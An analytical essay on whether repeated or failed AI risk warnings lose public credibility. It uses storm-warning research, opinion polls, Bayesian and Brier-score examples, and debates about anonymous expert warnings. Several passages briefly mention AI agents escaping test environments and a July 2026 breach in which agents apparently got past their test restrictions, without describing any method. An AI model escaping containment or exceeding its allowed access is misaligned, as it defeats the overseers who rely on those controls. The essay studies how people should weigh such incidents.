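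In September, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI* that he would rather be remembered as a boy who raised a false alarm than be eaten by the wolf. He argued that officials had failed to imagine the 11 September attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and that governments were making the same mistake with AI.

Friedman said he would stop warning when the United States and China started working together to defend water systems, power grids and the internet. Unlike a weather forecaster, who cancels a warning when the storm has passed, he tied his warning to what governments do. It could therefore continue for decades even if AI turned out to be harmless, or end while AI was still dangerous.

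Katja Grace argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. This is the cost-loss rule that Roulston and Smith applied to the same fable. She adds that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now accuse others of crying wolf for openly worrying about something that turned out fine.

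A commenter on the LessWrong essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that the neighbours have to run up the hill each time. An attack may be a hundred times worse than a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times worse for the neighbours. They would be right to stop coming after a while, and then nobody would respond to a real wolf.

AI warnings vary greatly in how much they cost to act on. Companies can improve how they contain test agents for a modest sum, and Saxe says the basic measures are already known. Pausing AI development would cost far more. A 1% chance of disaster could easily justify better containment, but justifying a pause would take either a higher probability or a very large harm.

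Another forum debate, *Should we cry "wolf"?*, was about whether to raise the alarm over small AI incidents to build support for action on larger ones. One commenter worried that this would damage their own ability to describe reality. Another preferred to explain each incident in detail, including how it relates to the larger risk. The siren in Carnation is evidence for the second approach, because residents heard the same message whether the dam had failed or a cable had got wet.

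### What the polls can show

If failed AI warnings have produced a cry-wolf effect, public concern should have fallen after them, or at least risen less than it otherwise would have. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked people whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
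|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

The large rise came after the release of ChatGPT and a widely reported statement in May 2023, in which AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Concern dropped by one point between the last two surveys, which came before and after the elections of late 2024. With about 5,000 people in each survey, the true change could be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about one, so concern is very unlikely to have collapsed after the false alarm about election fakes.

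A small cry-wolf effect may still exist. Pew's question combines different concerns about AI, so a rise in concern about jobs or schoolwork could have hidden a fall in concern about fakes. Few people may have known about the election warning or noticed that it failed. These surveys also came too early to show any effect of the Hugging Face breach or Coxon's resignation.

Support for regulation doesn't seem to have collapsed either. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of British people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% in 2024–25. Jones cites a later Ada Lovelace Institute figure of 89% support for regulation. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because people may answer a question about support differently from one about comfort.

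People can be highly concerned about AI without thinking about it much. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in Gallup's polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. They think most people worry about AI when a pollster asks but otherwise think about other things. A failed warning may have little effect on people who paid little attention to it.

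The reaction to the events of 2026 also doesn't fit a simple cry-wolf effect. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the Hugging Face breach produced a "smattering of headlines", while Coxon's resignation and extinction warning got far more attention. People had given similar warnings for over a decade, so if repetition had made the public stop listening, this one should have gone largely unnoticed. But the attention doesn't show that people believed Coxon, and some of the coverage consisted of people saying they didn't.

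None of these polls isolates the effect of a failed warning. Concern about AI also changes with new products, layoffs and other news, and everyone in a country lives through the same events, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. An experiment could create a comparison group by telling only a random half of participants how the GPT-2 and election warnings turned out. Researchers could then show everyone the same new warning and compare how many people in each half would support a specific precaution. Asking the same people again a few months later would show whether any effect lasted.

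## When AI risk warnings would lose credibility

Nobody has isolated the effect of a failed AI warning, so the best evidence on when people would stop listening comes from storms and sirens. It suggests checking for six conditions: the prediction was stated with near certainty or tied to a date, the alarm had no visible cause, responding was burdensome, the person giving the warning seemed to profit from it, warnings were repeated often without confirmed hits, and someone described a mild outcome as proof of safety.

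AI researchers discussed this problem before most of the recent warnings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites Breznitz and lists alarmism among the things that could stop society from assessing extinction risks properly. If too many concerns proved unreasonable, people could come to see the whole discussion as inflammatory and counterproductive.

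### Near-certain and dated claims

After an earthquake prediction that gave a date (probably Browning's) failed, nearly half of Atwood and Major's panel said they would pay less attention to the next prediction. Nobody asked the same questions of people who had heard a vaguer prediction, so this is weak evidence that giving a date made people more likely to discount later warnings. The salting experiment is better evidence that stating a probability helps people make good decisions, but the rise in trust could have been due to chance.

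Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested the point more directly in *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*, which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one study, people read about someone who had warned of a disaster that didn't occur. They considered the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warner had said how likely the disaster was.

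A worked example shows why the stated probability matters so much. Suppose a listener hears repeated warnings of a 10% chance of serious harm, and can't tell whether the warner is sound or an alarmist. Harm follows 10% of a sound warner's warnings but only 1% of an alarmist's. The probability of a mild outcome is therefore 0.90 with the sound warner and 0.99 with the alarmist, and ten independent mild outcomes multiply the odds that the warner is sound by:

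(0.90 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the warner had said 90%, a single mild outcome would multiply the odds by 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10. The table starts from even odds.

| What the listener sees | Odds on a sound warner multiplied by | Probability that the warner is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One mild outcome after a 10% warning | 0.91 | 48% |
| Ten mild outcomes after 10% warnings | 0.39 | 28% |
| One mild outcome after a 90% warning | 0.10 | 9% |
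| Ten mild outcomes and one harmful one after 10% warnings | 3.9 | 79% |

About 24 mild outcomes after 10% warnings damage credibility as much as one mild outcome after a 90% warning. One harmful outcome after a 10% warning multiplies the odds that the warnings are credible by 10, which offsets about 24 mild outcomes after such warnings.

A listener who has lost a lot of confidence in the warner may still have good reason to act. The chance of harm after a warning starts at 5.5%, halfway between 10% and 1%, and falls to 3.5% after ten mild outcomes. A precaution that prevents the harm is then still worthwhile if it costs less than 3.5% of the loss.

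When a low-probability disaster fails to happen, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) advises people to ask how likely it is now and whether that justifies precautions, rather than dismiss the person who warned of it. This is good advice after one mild outcome, but a long run of them should lower trust in the warner somewhat. If the alternative is the same alarmist, ten mild outcomes after 5% warnings would lower the odds that the warner is sound by about a third.

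The outcomes also have to be independent. If ten researchers warn about the same AI model and nothing happens, the listener has seen one mild outcome, not ten.

Few prominent AI warnings claim near-certainty. A safe decade might barely count against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years. Some warnings do have dates, though, and the public may hear more certainty than the warner expressed. In a mid-September Politico survey of 2,064 American adults, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If some of them got that idea from the warnings, they could see a safe decade as a failed 90% prediction.

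Leaving out dates and probabilities is a poor way to protect a warner's credibility. A commenter on Grace's *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that listeners treat someone who makes only unfalsifiable claims as a useless predictor from the start. A warner can't build up a good record without making claims that could be proved wrong.

### Alarms with no visible cause

The siren in Carnation went off when nothing was wrong with the dam, but it is weak evidence that such alarms destroy trust, because nobody counted how many people evacuated each time. Trainor's survey somewhat supports the idea, since most respondents considered the reason for a false alarm when defining the term.

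AI warnings vary widely in how much people can see of what prompted them. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face breach and published what they found. But when Anthropic warned about its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Those companies could check the claim themselves, but most people had to rely on what Anthropic said.

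*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, a blog post, argues that this damages credibility because the AI companies control the evidence, the timing and the interpretation. The public hears an alarm, but regulators have no neutral, repeatable test. The criticism is good, but publishing a full demonstration of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. Independent testers with private access could confirm the danger without publishing the method.

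Some AI safety researchers worry about the opposite problem, that people can see signs of danger but no alarm will make them respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in an essay that Longterm Wiki summarises. He wrote that a fire alarm is no better evidence of fire than smoke is, but that it lets people leave a building without fear of looking foolish, and that advanced AI has no equivalent. *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck* replies that people came to take climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without a single moment of alarm. If that is right, people who warn about AI need evidence that others can examine, but not one spectacular demonstration.

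A false warning can also persist because there is no visible evidence to disprove it. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, imagines someone who hears about several possible threats to humanity and gives each a 10% chance of being real. Clear evidence about any one of them would have about a 90% chance of making the person less worried. Over time, they would stop worrying about most of the risks that are easy to analyse but keep worrying about those that are hard to analyse. A sceptic can therefore reasonably ask whether extinction warnings have lasted because they are right or because nobody can check them.

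### Costly responses

The hurricane evidence on cost is fairly good. In Huang's survey, past unnecessary evacuations seemed to discourage people from evacuating both by making them expect obstacles and by making them expect a milder storm, and the first effect seemed about twice as large. But cost can stop people from acting even if they fully believe the warning, so a weak response to an expensive AI proposal wouldn't show that the warner had lost credibility.

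So far, most people have given up almost nothing by agreeing with AI warnings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, but slowing development could cost investors and workers a lot.

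SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) examines why people who fear AI keep using it. It cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

These answers are less contradictory than they look. A family that stays home in a hurricane puts itself in danger, but a person who stops using chatbots loses a useful tool without noticeably changing the chance that AI destroys humanity. Continuing to use chatbots is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe the warnings.

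The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a strong argument for investigating unlikely disasters, but it doesn't justify every precaution, because a precaution's benefits must still outweigh its drawbacks.

A long pause in AI development would test the credibility of AI risk warnings the most. If governments imposed one and no disaster followed, the people who had made sacrifices for it might feel like the families who sat in traffic to evacuate for Hurricane Rita. They would also have less consolation, because evacuees can see a hurricane come ashore somewhere else, but nobody could see what the cancelled AI systems would have done.

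### Warners who seem to profit

Storms and sirens provide very little evidence on whether warnings lose credibility when they come from people who profit from them, because the National Weather Service doesn't make money from tornadoes. Browning sold an expensive newsletter, yet many people believed him until the date he had predicted passed. In the evacuation game by Rigos and colleagues, people have reason to discount an authority whose interests differ from their own, but this result is theoretical.

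AI companies meet the condition because they sell the technology they warn about. The Straits Times column on doomsday hype calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and traces its use from GPT-2 to Mythos. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise argues that an extinction warning can advertise the technology's power. Mint's *AI doomsaying* links the warnings to the companies' plans to go public, since a story about dangerous agents gets more attention than one about better healthcare. Jones also suspects regulatory capture, in which large companies may want rules that raise costs for their smaller rivals.

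Big Technology's objection that pauses would hurt the companies is persuasive for a warning that AI might kill everyone. It is less persuasive for a warning that a new model is extremely good at finding security flaws, because security departments may well want to buy that model.

What should matter to a listener is how often a company would warn about a harmless model. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and the company warns about 90% of those. If it also warns about 80% of harmless models for publicity, the chance that a model is dangerous after a warning is only:

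0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) ≈ 11%

If it warns about only 10% of harmless models, the chance is 50%. The company profits from publicity in both cases, but only the first habit makes its warnings nearly useless. Outsiders could estimate the difference by testing models after release and recording which warnings were justified.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reports that 74% of the 1,202 people in the same poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Since the two shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

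Distrust of a company can even make a warning more believable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in the industry by averaging answers to three questions: whether people trust AI companies, think developers put safety over profits, and think developers can control every version of an AI. Doubting that developers can control their AI lowers someone's trust score but gives them reason to take a warning seriously. To test whether a profit motive damages credibility, researchers would have to ask separately whether people think whoever gives the warning is sincere.

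### Many warnings without a confirmed hit

Researchers have studied repeated false alarms more than any other condition, and their results conflict. Simmons and Sutter's 2009 study linked a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio to 12–29% more tornado deaths. Trainor found that people sheltered less often where the ratio was higher, but the southeastern survey found no effect. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, many false alarms lowered what people would pay for protection by about 8%. A small to moderate effect seems most likely.

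Even people whose county had received only false tornado warnings could see tornadoes on the news and knew that forecasters were sometimes right. Someone who hears warnings about human extinction can't look up an earlier case of it.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has said that people were starting to discount AI warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. Polls show little sign of this. In the September 2026 Politico survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with the 53% in the October 2025 YouGov survey. The wording differs too much to prove a rise, because someone who sees a "moderate risk" may still think extinction unlikely. But if belief had collapsed, the later figure should have been lower.

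Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. The earlier improvement fits Roose's claim, since people could have relaxed as one prediction after another failed, but they could also have simply found AI useful.

Grace proposes scoring the collected predictions of a person or movement instead of denouncing anyone whose warning doesn't come true. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, someone who said 10% scores 0.01 and someone who said 90% scores 0.81.

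Such a record would quickly show which warners are overconfident, but would take much longer to distinguish a sound warner from a complacent one. If the true risk is 10%, someone who always says 10% will average a score of 0.090, and someone who always says 1% will average 0.098, where lower is better. Until the first disaster, the complacent forecaster will have the better score. The method therefore works best for frequent events, such as AI agents getting out of test environments, and can't score extinction warnings.

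### Mild outcomes described as proof of safety

The near-miss experiments are fairly good evidence that people become less cautious after escaping a danger with no visible harm, but they don't show how large the effect would be in real life. Some AI warnings have already been followed by no visible harm. According to the Straits Times column, "nothing happened" after OpenAI released GPT-2 except more interest in the company. That is fair to say of GPT-2, but it tells us little about the far more capable models that followed.

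A mild outcome is better evidence of safety when the system has been severely tested. If millions of people have used a model for years and many have tried to misuse it, the lack of serious harm is real evidence that the model is safe, just as surviving several hurricanes is evidence that a house is sturdy. If the company withheld the model or governments restricted it, the lack of harm is weaker evidence, as when a storm turns away before reaching the house.

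A successful response can also make a warning look false, as another commenter on Grace's post notes. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting the way computers stored dates. When few systems failed on 1 January, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. The same could happen if an AI company quietly fixed a serious flaw, because the public would remember the warning but not know about the repair.

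Professional training doesn't prevent people from judging a warning by its outcome. Caviola and colleagues found that even judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justified if the disaster didn't occur, although the warner had the same information either way.

Reassurances can also turn out to be wrong. Friedman opens his column on AI with Donald Trump's remark in early 2020 that the coronavirus would "miraculously" go away by April. People who treat a mild outcome as proof that AI is safe are also making a forecast, and anyone keeping a fair record would score those forecasts as well as the warnings.

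### Differences between storm and AI warnings

Most Americans get their tornado warnings from one agency, so a false alarm counts against that agency. AI warnings come from companies, academics, campaigners and former employees, who often disagree with each other. ARCHES describes the danger that a careless warner could damage a careful one's credibility, but listeners may instead learn to tell them apart.

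Many sources together also produce more false alarms than any one of them does. Suppose ten researchers each predict a disaster in a different year of the next decade, and it happens in the tenth year. Critics can cite a new failed prediction in each of the first nine years, even though each researcher warned only once and one of them was right.

Weather forecasters have issued thousands of warnings that proved correct, which offset their false alarms, while people who warn about AI risk have very few. The public therefore probably judges AI warnings more by the warner's motives and reputation. An early failure is also more damaging because there are few past successes to offset it. But people know that AI is improving quickly, so they may not treat a mild outcome from 2019 as a guide to the next warning.

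Most AI warnings are calls for laws, standards or slower development. A legislature has to pass a safety law only once, whereas a family must decide whether to shelter every time a tornado siren sounds. The law could keep protecting people long after they stop paying attention to warnings. In this respect, the cry-wolf effect should do less harm to AI policy than to tornado safety, as long as people believe the warners at least once.

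Public belief in AI risk doesn't lead to policy as directly as a family's belief in a tornado warning leads them to take shelter. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, but according to The Straits Times' report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, little federal action had followed the calls for it. Continued inaction could result from lobbying, disagreement over the details or competition with China, and researchers who looked only at the inaction could mistake any of these for a cry-wolf effect.

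After a hurricane hits as forecast, survivors can trust the next forecast more, but nobody could confirm a warning about extinction from AI in time to help. People can only confirm warnings about smaller AI disasters, then decide how much that should affect their trust in warnings about extinction.

### Small incidents as confirmation

Many people who worry about AI think small incidents make warnings more credible. On this view, the Hugging Face breach was a partial hit for earlier warnings about AI agents. In the Bayesian example, one hit could offset about 24 mild outcomes, so a few real incidents would outweigh many quiet years.

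The polls from autumn 2026 are consistent with this view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll agreed with the statement in its title.

But these polls can't show that the incidents caused the worry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With samples of about 1,300, a three-point rise could easily be chance. The breach also happened in July, before the August poll, while Coxon's resignation and the industry's calls for a slowdown came between the two polls.

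An incident *should* make someone more worried about extinction only if it was more likely to happen if the extinction warnings are right than if they are wrong. Suppose a listener thinks the warnings about AI have a 10% chance of being right, and that a breach like the one in July had an 80% chance of happening by now if they are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. The breach then doubles the odds that the warnings are right, which raises the probability to about 18%. Someone who shares Higgins's view might say the restrictions were so badly built that a breach was 80% likely in either case. For that person the probability stays at 10%, although the breach still confirms the narrower warning that agents can escape from tests.

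People who warn about AI risk could lose this advantage by exaggerating. In *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a wolf the size of a chihuahua stands for a small incident. One commenter preferred to say truthfully that people should prepare for a real wolf, because the owners clearly hadn't trained the miniature one well. It would be sensible to describe the Hugging Face breach the same way, as evidence of poor control but not as a catastrophe, so that critics can't discredit the warning by pointing out that no customers were harmed.

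### When fear of crying wolf keeps people quiet

Overestimating the cry-wolf effect also does harm, because people who see a real danger may stay silent. Caviola and colleagues asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their willingness to warn society at 5.25 if they could do it anonymously and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

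In a survey, 500 AI researchers were more worried about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but major AI risk than for warning of a likely but smaller one. If researchers act on this worry, the public will hear too little about unlikely disasters from cautious experts and relatively more from people who don't mind being wrong. That could lower the quality of AI warnings.

Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. These would probably bring in more warnings, but listeners couldn't check an anonymous expert's record or interests, and an expert with no reputation at stake has less reason to be careful. An institution could reduce these problems by confirming each expert's credentials, privately scoring their earlier warnings, and publishing the score, but not the name, with each new warning.
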